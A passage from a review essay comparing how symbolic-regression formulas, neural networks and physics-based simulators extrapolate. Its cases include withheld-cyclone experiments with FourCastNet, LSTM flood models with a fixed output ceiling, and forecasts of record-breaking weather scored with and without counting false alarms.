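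SeTGAP's success isn't strictly a reversal either. With noise-free data, its mean squared error inside the training range was below 0.01 on every problem, so it lost little accuracy there. When a program recovers the exact law, that law should predict at least as well as a black-box model both inside and outside that range.

*UniSymNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar comparison on older and mostly shorter formulas, with test ranges twice as long as the training ranges. On $x^{2/3}$ and $x^3 + x^2 + x$, two formula-finding programs and two black-box models all fitted the training data well, but the formulas extrapolated better.

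*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tests programs that use language models to propose equations. Of its 239 tasks, 111 are transformed versions of known physical models and 128 are new. The best program, using language models from early 2025, scored only 31%. According to *DASS* (2026), each new task has 4,000 training points, 500 test points from the same ranges, and 500 extrapolation test points where at least one variable, typically time, falls outside its training range, mostly above it.

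Researchers disagree about how to score such benchmarks. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) mainly uses prediction error, measured separately inside and strictly outside the training range. *ERBench* (2026) favors counting how often a program recovers the known formula, because test data outside the training range may not distinguish good models from bad ones.

One of Morales and Sheppard's problems shows how that can happen. The true formula was

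$$\frac{x_0^4}{x_0^4+1} + \frac{x_1^4}{x_1^4+1},$$

and a program called TaylorGP once answered with the constant 2. That misses everything interesting about the function. But when both variables are larger than 5 in size, the true value is always between 1.996 and 2, so the constant would extrapolate better than the neural network did. Counting recovered formulas avoids this problem, but it only works when someone already knows the answer.

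### Why the test problems favour short formulas

These benchmarks use much the same mathematical functions as the programs they test. The test formulas of Li and colleagues consist mostly of powers, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, and so do the formulas their program can build. The program had also trained on at least 1.5 million random formulas made from these functions before it saw any test data. From a standard set of physics equations, Morales and Sheppard kept only the 78 that their method could represent, to be fair to the method. That is reasonable for comparing search programs with one another, but it is a poor way to test whether formulas extrapolate better than networks.

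The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a model can have a general advantage outside the data only if its bias matches the world. In these benchmarks, the researcher creates that match by choosing the equations that generate the data. If the test data came instead from a ReLU network with random weights, a search for short formulas would almost certainly fail to recover the function, while another ReLU network would at least continue in straight lines, as the true function does. That result would not be evidence that ReLU networks describe nature.

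The physics equations are better evidence because scientists found them by studying nature. However, they cover only cases where a short law exists and somebody has already found it. The dark matter result is valuable partly because it avoids this problem.

Real data are usually messier than benchmark data, which typically include every variable that matters and often have no noise. Adding noise equal to 1% of the spread of the outcome left SeTGAP's mean squared error on one problem at about 0.001 inside the training range but raised it from 0.3 to 205 outside. Morales and Sheppard attribute this to an exponential term, in which a slightly wrong constant matters more as the input grows. Even a formula with the right form can therefore extrapolate badly. For example, if a program fits $e^{1.201x}$ when the true function is $e^{1.2x}$, the error is 0.11 at $x = 3$ and 8 at $x = 6$.

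### Wrong formulas that fit

A program can also find a formula with the wrong form that fits almost perfectly. On one set of 22 test formulas, Li and colleagues' program explained over 99% of the variation in the data in every run, but it recovered the true formula in only 41% of runs. In another set, the true formula was

$$\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1,$$

and the program returned

$$8.04\,\sin^2(0.365x)\cos^2(0.824x) - 1.$$

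Between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the true expression and the program's formula differ by at most 0.02. At $x = 3$, the true value is −1.41 and the program's formula gives 2.91. Both expressions are short and readable, and the wrong one does not look suspicious.

This is more likely to happen when the data cover a narrow range. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of the standard physics equations, citing Newton's law of gravitation as an example. In the benchmark's version, each coordinate of one mass lies between 3 and 4 and each coordinate of the other between 1 and 2, so the distance between the masses varies only from about 1.7 to 5.2. According to Morales and Sheppard, the only program reported to have recovered the law was AI Feynman, which drew on known physics by using the variables' units as well as the numerical data.

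Unlike most of this literature, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, start from the premise that formulas found by genetic search tend to make extreme predictions outside their data. They used six existing datasets, including two about wine, and counted the 10% of points in the sparsest regions as extrapolation, which is a mild form of it. They trained a "teacher" model, used it to label invented points in the sparse regions, and then retrained a "student" on the real and invented points. They tried both formulas and neural networks in each role.

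The study reports changes in error rather than the errors themselves, so the two kinds of model can be compared only indirectly. If training on points generated by a network makes a formula more accurate in the sparse regions, the network was probably the better predictor there. On a dataset called AF2, the network's points cut the formulas' error by about half in the sparse regions and by slightly more elsewhere. When the network was instead trained on points generated by the formulas, its error in the sparse regions rose to between four and five times its former level. The network therefore seems to have predicted better than the formulas both in the sparse regions and elsewhere.

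The results for red wine were different. The study chose one of its formulas by balancing accuracy against simplicity. Points from the network lowered that formula's error by 7% in the dense regions but raised it by 31% in the sparse ones. Points from the formula raised the network's error by 9% in the dense regions and lowered it by 22% in the sparse ones. This pattern would be expected if the network were more accurate in the dense regions and the formula more accurate in the sparse ones. But points from a random forest also lowered the network's error in the sparse regions, by 34%, so the network may simply have fit the data poorly.

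### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A black box might contain a compact law that nobody has extracted, in which case it could extrapolate as well as the law does. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such a law in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained it to predict planets' positions from earlier ones, and it learned to do so very accurately.

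The transformer, which already predicted orbits, was then trained further to give the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it was using gravity to predict the orbits, but the forces it gave implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. In another test, it showed little tendency to generalise based on the quantities that determine motion in Newtonian mechanics.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the forces failed to emerge. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens (the small units into which the orbits were divided) and a transformer the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The paper compares what the transformer learned to Kepler's laws, which describe the shape of planetary orbits but do not explain what causes them. Kepler's ellipses do not extrapolate to a comet that passes the Sun once and never returns, because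 its path is a hyperbola, whereas Newton's law covers both kinds of orbit.

An earlier experiment by Cranmer and colleagues suggests that whether a network represents the true forces in a system depends partly on the network's structure. They trained graph networks on simulated particles that attract one another by an inverse-square law in two dimensions. One network could pass messages of 100 numbers between particles, and another could pass only two, the number needed to describe a force in two dimensions. Both predicted the particles' accelerations equally well. In the two-number network, the messages matched the true forces almost perfectly, apart from a change of coordinates ($R^2 = 0.993$). In the 100-number network, the two most variable numbers in the message were almost unrelated to the forces ($R^2 = 0.004$).

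Accuracy on familiar data therefore couldn't show which network had learned the force. The tests of the transformer's forces measured what it had learned, not its error on unfamiliar orbits, so they don't show that a network without the force must fail on those orbits. A patchwork of rules of thumb might work for orbits quite close to the training data, but probably not for the comet.

### A cloud formula moved to new data

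Many quantities that scientists want to predict have no exact law to recover. One is cloud cover, the share of a climate model's grid cell that contains cloud, which models have to estimate with an approximate rule. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for such a rule in the output of a global simulation with a grid fine enough to represent storms. They compared rules of varying complexity and found a new equation by combining symbolic regression with physical constraints, such as the requirement that cloud cover stay between 0% and 100%, which a formula fitted without constraints might violate. They chose this approximation for its balance of accuracy and simplicity.

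Grundner and colleagues then moved the equation from the simulation to a reanalysis, where the clouds reflect real observations as well as a simulator. They could retune it with few new samples. Having few constants helps because a small sample can determine them much more easily than the weights of a large network.

But retuning an equation's constants is a weaker test than the one the dark matter formula passed. Cranmer and colleagues kept that formula's constants fixed when they applied it to denser halos, whereas the cloud equation kept its form but got new constants. Retuning requires some data from the new conditions, and none exist yet for clouds in a warmer climate.

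## Weather and river models retrained without the strongest events

Researchers can test how a model handles unprecedented conditions without waiting for them to occur. They remove the strongest storms or floods from the training data, train the model from scratch, and test it on events as strong as those they removed. They then know exactly what the data lacked, which is hard to establish for a real weather record, and they already have the correct results to compare with the model's predictions.

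An early version of this experiment used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution traces a butterfly-shaped path. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Scher and Messori's 2019 finding that a network trained on the whole path reproduced it almost perfectly. When they cut part of the path out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

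### Forecasting cyclones without strong cyclones in the data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the experiment on real weather. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The training data came from ERA5 for 1979–2015, in five versions:

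| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
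| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and 988 hPa in ERA5 roughly marks the start of Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. Each sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so removing a cyclone also removes that day's ordinary weather everywhere else. The random version controls for this loss. The researchers trained five networks on each version, starting from different random weights, to separate the effect of the data from luck. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors. In a later account of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say such experiments are uncommon because developers usually use that much computing to improve forecasts.

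The test cases were 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which roughly corresponds to Category 5. For each storm, each of a version's five networks made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 255 forecasts.

A typical case is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. In almost all forecasts from the full and random versions, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened again, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

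Over the 20 storms, this version had some skill for about a day when forecasts began before a storm reached 988 hPa. Once the real storm passed that threshold, the forecast storm almost stopped intensifying, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began after the storm had passed the threshold, the network predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

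The network's forecasts therefore went about 8 hPa below the lowest tropical pressure in its training data, while the real storms went at least 18 hPa below it. This extrapolation was too small to be useful. A developer who checked only the standard scores would not have noticed the problem, because all three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. The version trained without strong cyclones also matched the full version on cyclone tracks and on Category 1–2 storms.

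The network's training data still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these examples didn't help it with the Category 5 storms. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen reliably as its pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and low pressure there often comes with light winds. The training data therefore included pressures like those of the Category 5 storms, but not together with similar winds and surroundings.

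Examples from another tropical ocean did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast intensification for every storm tested there, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 storms. The result for the North Atlantic was similar, but that test was easier because Atlantic storms accounted for only about 9% of the samples removed from the version without any strong cyclones, compared with about half for Western Pacific storms.

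Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relationship. Away from the surface, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone nearly balances the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

Here $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the wind speed around it, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The full version violated it about as badly as the version trained without strong cyclones, yet could forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the violation probably doesn't explain the other version's failure. For the same reason, the researchers doubt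 that forcing a network to satisfy the equation would be enough to fix that failure.

The experiment provides only one of the two errors in $C_{\text{out}}$, because no physics-based simulator was recalibrated without strong cyclones. A simulator's equations of motion would stay the same without that data, but a fair comparison would require recalibrating its fitted rules for clouds and turbulence. Its storms would probably still intensify past 988 hPa, since that pressure has no special role in the equations, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate the simulator would be.

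The result also comes from one network, released in 2022. Sun and colleagues expect it to apply to newer networks because they learn in much the same way. That is less certain now that Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute it for forecasts of real records and a recent withholding experiment with rainfall had a different outcome. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), researchers removed 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave their model, StormGen, the initial rainfall of each missing storm and a general setting for extreme storms, and had it generate 32 possible continuations.

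Many of the generated storms fell in the excluded range, and some approached the longest and most intense of the excluded storms. A learned model can therefore go beyond its training data. But StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's, because StormGen was set to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. The researchers also excluded storms by combinations of duration and intensity, so StormGen's training data may have included short storms that were just as intense.

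### Learning from storms in other places

The same group calls this transfer between regions "translocation". In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a model extrapolates if it learns to predict an extreme event from weaker events in the same place. It translocates if it learns from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar causes.

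One example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. The ERA5 reanalysis spreads the rain over a wider area, with a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours for a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm.

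| Forecast of peak 12-hour rainfall around Dubai | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days ahead | about 41 mm | – |
| 5 days ahead | 55 mm | about 25 mm |
| 1 day ahead | – | 44 mm |
| ERA5 | 60 mm | 60 mm |

Both networks learned from ERA5 and forecast more rain than the local maximum of 33 mm, although FuXi did so only at short range. The wind and humidity around Dubai were each unusual but had occurred there before. Together they carried more moisture northwards than in any local training example. However, the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much moisture and rain. The wettest produced 126 mm in 12 hours.

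The case for translocation is plausible but indirect. Proving it would require retraining GraphCast without those other storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, and that was too expensive. Instead, they calculated how much GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai would change if each input changed slightly. Inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence, even on a forecast only six hours ahead. They take this as a sign that the network could draw on distant storms during training.

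That calculation shows which parts of today's weather affect the forecast, not which past storms shaped the network. Translocation doesn't seem to need such wide influence anyway. GraphCast applies the same learned functions everywhere, so training on a storm over Japan adjusts the weights that later produce the forecast for Dubai. The cyclone experiment is better evidence because the researchers removed the storms from the training data.

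The Dubai study found no evidence of extrapolation, but it had no good way to test for it. It examined the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type in 2020–2023, which reached 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though all five rainfalls were within the range of its training data. A similar shortfall on a stronger storm would therefore not show that GraphCast can't extrapolate.

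Sun and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and squared error makes this worse. If a network forecasts a sharp burst of rain 50 kilometres from where it falls, squared error penalizes it twice, once for the rain that didn't come and once for the rain it missed, so a vague patch of moderate rain gets a better score. Smoothing increases with the length of the forecast, which would explain why FuXi predicted 44 mm for Dubai a day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead, even though the event was equally rare in both forecasts.

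The European Centre's physics-based simulator also forecast the Dubai storm fairly accurately, but the study didn't compare it with the networks.

### River floods and a rival that people can read

Hydrologists have included an interpretable model in experiments that withhold the strongest events from training. The models predict a river's daily flow from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into it. The interpretable model, HBV, is a conceptual model, which treats the catchment as a few connected stores of water. Rain and melted snow fill the stores, each store drains at a rate proportional to the water in it, and snow melts in proportion to how far the temperature is above a threshold. HBV has about a dozen constants to fit for each river, plus two for the delay before water reaches the gauge. It is longer than a law like Newton's, but a person can follow what happens to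 the water.

The usual black-box alternative is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes a year of daily weather as input and summarizes it in a list of numbers that it updates at each time step. Hydrologists commonly train one LSTM on hundreds of catchments at once and include facts about each catchment, such as its soil and vegetation, in the input.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, compared an LSTM with the Sacramento model, another conceptual model, on 498 catchments in the United States. For each river, they estimated the five-year flood, the peak flow that has a 20% chance of being exceeded in any given year. They trained both models only on years without a larger flood and tested them on years with one. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

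$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the predicted flow and $\bar y$ is the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

The LSTM's median score in the flood years was 0.81, against 0.66 for the Sacramento model. In an ordinary test, with training on 1981–1995 and testing on 1996–2014, the scores were 0.71 and 0.63. Both models scored higher in the flood years because flow varies more in wet years, which makes the average flow, the baseline for the score, a worse guess. But the LSTM's lead also grew, from 0.08 to 0.15. The Sacramento model underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 31%, compared with 17% for the LSTM, and its error on flood peaks grew faster as the floods became rarer.

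Frame and colleagues also tested the US National Water Model, a physics-based simulator. For floods expected once every 25 to 100 years, its peak errors were slightly smaller than the LSTM's. But its operators had not excluded extreme floods when calibrating it, which gave it an advantage. The test also included only 276 yearly peaks of that size.

A fourth model, an LSTM that conserves water, did worse than the ordinary LSTM in the flood years. Its memory holds amounts of water in millimetres, and any rain that enters has to stay in storage or leave. Frame and colleagues had expected this to help with unprecedented rain, because an ordinary LSTM can lose the excess. They argue that a constraint only narrows the set of functions a network can represent, so it is valuable only if it helps training find a better one. But a constraint might also help by ruling out functions that fit the data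 but go wrong beyond it. Here it evidently didn't help, perhaps because rainfall records are inaccurate. If a gauge misses part of a storm, a model that conserves water can't add the missing water.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the experiment on 531 US catchments with HBV as the conceptual model. They added a hybrid that uses an LSTM to set the constants for 16 copies of HBV and averages their predicted flows. The hybrid keeps HBV's stores, so a person can still inspect how much water is in the ground or the snow, but the LSTM controls how the stores behave.

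| Median NSE | Ordinary test, Frame and colleagues | Flood years, Frame and colleagues | Flood years, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | – |
| Hybrid of LSTM and HBV | – | – | 0.71 |
| Conceptual model | 0.63 (Sacramento) | 0.66 (Sacramento) | 0.64 (HBV) |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | – |

The LSTM again has the better median scores, but these cover every day of the year, and most days in a flood year are ordinary. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also compared the models on flood peaks alone. The LSTM had slightly smaller errors on peaks up to the 25-year flood. Beyond that, the hybrid did about as well, and on floods rarer than once in 100 years, so did HBV. The differences between the LSTM and the hybrid were smaller than the differences between copies of the same model trained from different random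 starts. On the rarest floods, the more legible models therefore seem to be about as accurate as the LSTM, but not clearly more accurate. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a slightly different experiment by Song and others (2024), in which a similar hybrid did beat the LSTM.

Translocation may also have helped the LSTM. Both studies set the flood threshold separately for each river, so a flow that counted as extreme on a dry river could be an ordinary spring flow on a wet one. The LSTM trained on all the rivers together and could learn from such cases, while each conceptual model had data only from its own river. Training on many rivers is an advantage for predicting floods, but it means that many of the withheld floods may have been within the LSTM's training regime. A stricter experiment would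 remove every flow above a fixed level from all the rivers.

### A ceiling below the training data

Baste and colleagues object that withholding the largest floods from training is unrealistic, because nobody building a flood model would discard them. They trained an LSTM and a hybrid model on 196 Swiss catchments with those floods included. Then they replaced the rain on very wet days with the heavier rain that engineers use to design infrastructure, up to an amount expected once in 300 years.

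The LSTM turned out to have a ceiling that anyone with access to its weights can calculate. Its prediction is a weighted sum of 64 memory outputs, $h_1$ to $h_{64}$, and the functions inside the network keep each output between −1 and 1. Therefore

$$\hat y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i h_i \;<\; b + \sum_{i=1}^{64} |w_i|,$$

whatever the weather. Converted to units of flow, the limit averaged 73 mm per day over five trained networks (flow in millimetres is the depth of water if spread over the catchment). In practice, the predictions never rose above 60 mm, even when the researchers supplied an absurd 1,000 mm of rain per day for several days.

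The training data included a flood of 183 mm per day and 66 days with flows above 73 mm. The network therefore couldn't reproduce the largest floods in that data, so extrapolation doesn't fully explain its failure. Such floods made up about 0.01% of the data, and fitting them might have reduced accuracy on ordinary days. On an ordinary test period, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid.

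For the three catchments with the most runoff, the 300-year rainfall was on average 39% heavier than the 50-year rainfall. The LSTM's peak flow rose by only 6%, while the hybrid's rose by 51%. The LSTM's memory outputs were not all at their limits during one-day storms. Part of the cause of its small rise was its gates, which control how much new information enters the memory and how much old information stays. During the heaviest one-day rain, the gates kept much of the new information out, so the extra rain added little to the predicted flow.

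A larger LSTM with 256 memory outputs, trained on Swiss and American rivers together, reached 110 mm per day, still far below the largest flood in its training data, 299 mm. The hybrid has no fixed ceiling, but its highest prediction was 144 mm, also below the Swiss record of 183 mm.

Hydrologists expect flow to rise faster than rainfall in extreme storms, because soaked ground absorbs little of the extra rain. The hybrid's flow rose roughly in proportion to the rain, as expected from stores that drain in proportion to their contents. This is more plausible than the LSTM's levelling off, but the hybrid's predictions may still be too low for the largest storms. Baste and colleagues couldn't measure either model's error, because the storms were hypothetical and there were no observed flows to compare with.

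## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Forecasts of real weather records, unlike those of the hypothetical Swiss storms, can be compared with what happened. Besides the 162,751 heat records of 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, all on land and relative to the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. The number of independent events is much smaller. Neighbouring cells count separately, as do midnight and noon of the same day, so one heatwave can supply thousands of records.

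### The reversal between ordinary weather and records

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned forecasters (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution simulator of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four are deterministic, so each issues one forecast instead of a range of possibilities. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times.

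For record heat, cold and wind, the order reversed, and HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time up to ten days. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The pattern was the same in 2020, when the tropical Pacific was cooling towards La Niña, and in 2018, when it was warming towards El Niño. Advocates of compact laws describe the same reversal outside the training regime, but here the more accurate model was a large simulator rather than a compact law.

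The learned models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records of every kind. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's error was roughly constant for cold records, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues inferred from the learned models' growing errors that their forecasts have an implicit cap.

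However, the version of GraphCast used to forecast 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, while the records were relative to 2017. Some of GraphCast's "records" were therefore within the local range of its training data.

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of the study's authors, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, noted that the three learned models belong to an "older generation". Newer models estimate probabilities by producing many possible forecasts, and several groups have since tested them on record-breaking weather. But part of the dispute is about how to interpret the older models' errors.

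### Why a perfect average falls short of a record

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the conditional mean, which is the average of the outcomes still possible given what is known when the forecast starts. If everything known on Monday implies that Wednesday's temperature has a bell-curve distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 38 °C.

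Now suppose the local record is 40 °C, and someone checks the forecast only on the Wednesdays that break it. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the outcomes above a threshold $t$ average

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y>t] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the area to its left.

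| Outcomes included | Share of all outcomes | Their average | Shortfall of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, by 1.6 to 1.9 degrees for every two degrees added to the threshold. Yet the forecast is the best possible one, and the example sets no upper limit on it. If Monday's conditions pointed to a mean of 45 °C, the forecast would be 45 °C.

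Van Velthoven and colleagues proved a general version of this that doesn't assume a bell curve. Whenever outcomes on both sides of a threshold are possible, an ideal mean forecast underpredicts the outcomes above it on average, and raising the threshold can't reduce the shortfall. They add that the proof holds for a fixed forecast situation. Real data mix many situations in proportions that change as the threshold rises, so real curves may not follow the pattern exactly. Even so, a perfect forecaster of averages would tend to show a bias that grows with the margin, so such a bias isn't evidence of a cap.

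The argument explains the learned models' errors better than it explains HRES's advantage. If HRES's forecast were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would still average 38 °C on the Wednesdays above 40 °C and fall short by the same 3.1 degrees, because the draw is independent of what later happens. Its scatter would also raise its root-mean-square error to 3.8 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the mean. HRES's smaller errors on records must therefore come from something else. HRES might have used better information about those days, forecast extremes too often, or been evaluated against a reference dataset that suited it. The learned models might also have smoothed their forecasts more than an ideal mean would. The later studies give some support to several of these explanations.

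### Scores and false alarms

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because false alarms on other days are never counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. In the example above, forecasting 41.1 °C every time gives the smallest squared error on record days, although about five Wednesdays in six stay below 40 °C.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in two ways. They plotted precision (the share of forecast records that happened) against recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). This comparison counts false alarms, and HRES still did better. They also selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES had smaller errors there too. But this second check leaves out every case in which only one model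 predicted a record, and those cases would include most of the false alarms of a model that exaggerates.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues returned to the question in October 2026 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhongwei Zhang was also the lead author of the original study. The paper compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer learned model, Aurora, on the records of 2022. All four models started from the same estimate of current weather, and their forecasts were checked against estimates of the same kind.

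By squared error on observed records alone, HRES was again generally the best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times. Another score also counts false alarms, and by that one HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times. The numbers for heat, pooled over lead times from one to ten days, show how both can be true:

| Heat records, 2022 | Actual records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Forecast records per actual record |
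|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more of the heat records than the learned models did, but it also forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. Exaggeration probably explains some of its advantage on heat. It can't explain all of the advantage on cold and wind, because HRES forecast nearly as many of those records as occurred (0.95 and 0.99 per actual record) and still missed fewer than the learned models.

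The score that counts false alarms also weights errors unequally, penalizing false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 followed by an outcome of 41 adds 1 to the score, while a forecast of 41 followed by an outcome of 39 adds 3. Biegert and colleagues point out that this weighting would be wrong for anyone who loses more from a missed disaster than from a false alarm, and most people who issue heat warnings are in that position. They also found that the four models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, and that most of the difference in scores came from how the models turned that information into forecast values.

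In an earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the information in each model's forecasts directly. A biased forecast can still be informative, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees low still ranks days correctly by temperature and can be corrected using its past errors. The researchers applied the same kind of correction to every model. For each grid cell and lead time, they used past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, requiring only that a higher forecast never imply a lower outcome. They then scored only the probabilities for values beyond the record.

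After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time on the monthly records of 2020 for temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall. The October study applied the same method to different data from a different year. There, HRES did better at short lead times, and no model was consistently better at longer ones.

These results describe what a forecaster could get out of each model, not the forecasts that the model issues. The method also fitted its correction to the same year that it scored. This is a particular weakness for records, because only a third of the grid cells had a heat record in 2020, and in those cells the record was part of both the fit and the test. All the models shared this advantage, so the ranking may well be right. When the researchers fitted the correction to 2018–2019 and tested it on 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held, but they report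 this check for the most extreme 1% of values, not for records.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

An ensemble avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single simulation. Forecasters run a model dozens of times with small differences, and the share of runs (called members) that break the record is the forecast probability. In the bell-curve example, a good ensemble would give a 16% chance of passing 40 °C even though its average is 38 °C. To judge such forecasts, researchers use proper scores, which give the best average result to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

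*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). It tests forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, with records defined relative to 1979–2017.

Physics-based ensembles often have known errors at ground level, which weather services correct before issuing a forecast. The researchers therefore included a corrected version of the ensemble. For each grid cell and lead time, they fitted a six-constant formula to the ensemble's 2018 and 2019 forecasts. The formula shifts the average, accounts for the season and adjusts the spread.

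| Heat records, 2022 | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. It is a proper score.

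The gap in missed records in the first column is more striking, but it is little evidence about physics, because a short formula fitted to two years of old forecasts was enough to remove it. The raw ensemble's members were too close together, and the true value was above all of them far more often than below all of them. In the second column, the correction closed only a little over half of the gap to WeatherNext 2, and the learned ensembles kept a clear advantage. The correction also made the ensemble overpredict records. About 0.7 records occurred for every one that its probabilities implied, compared with 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 for the raw ensemble.

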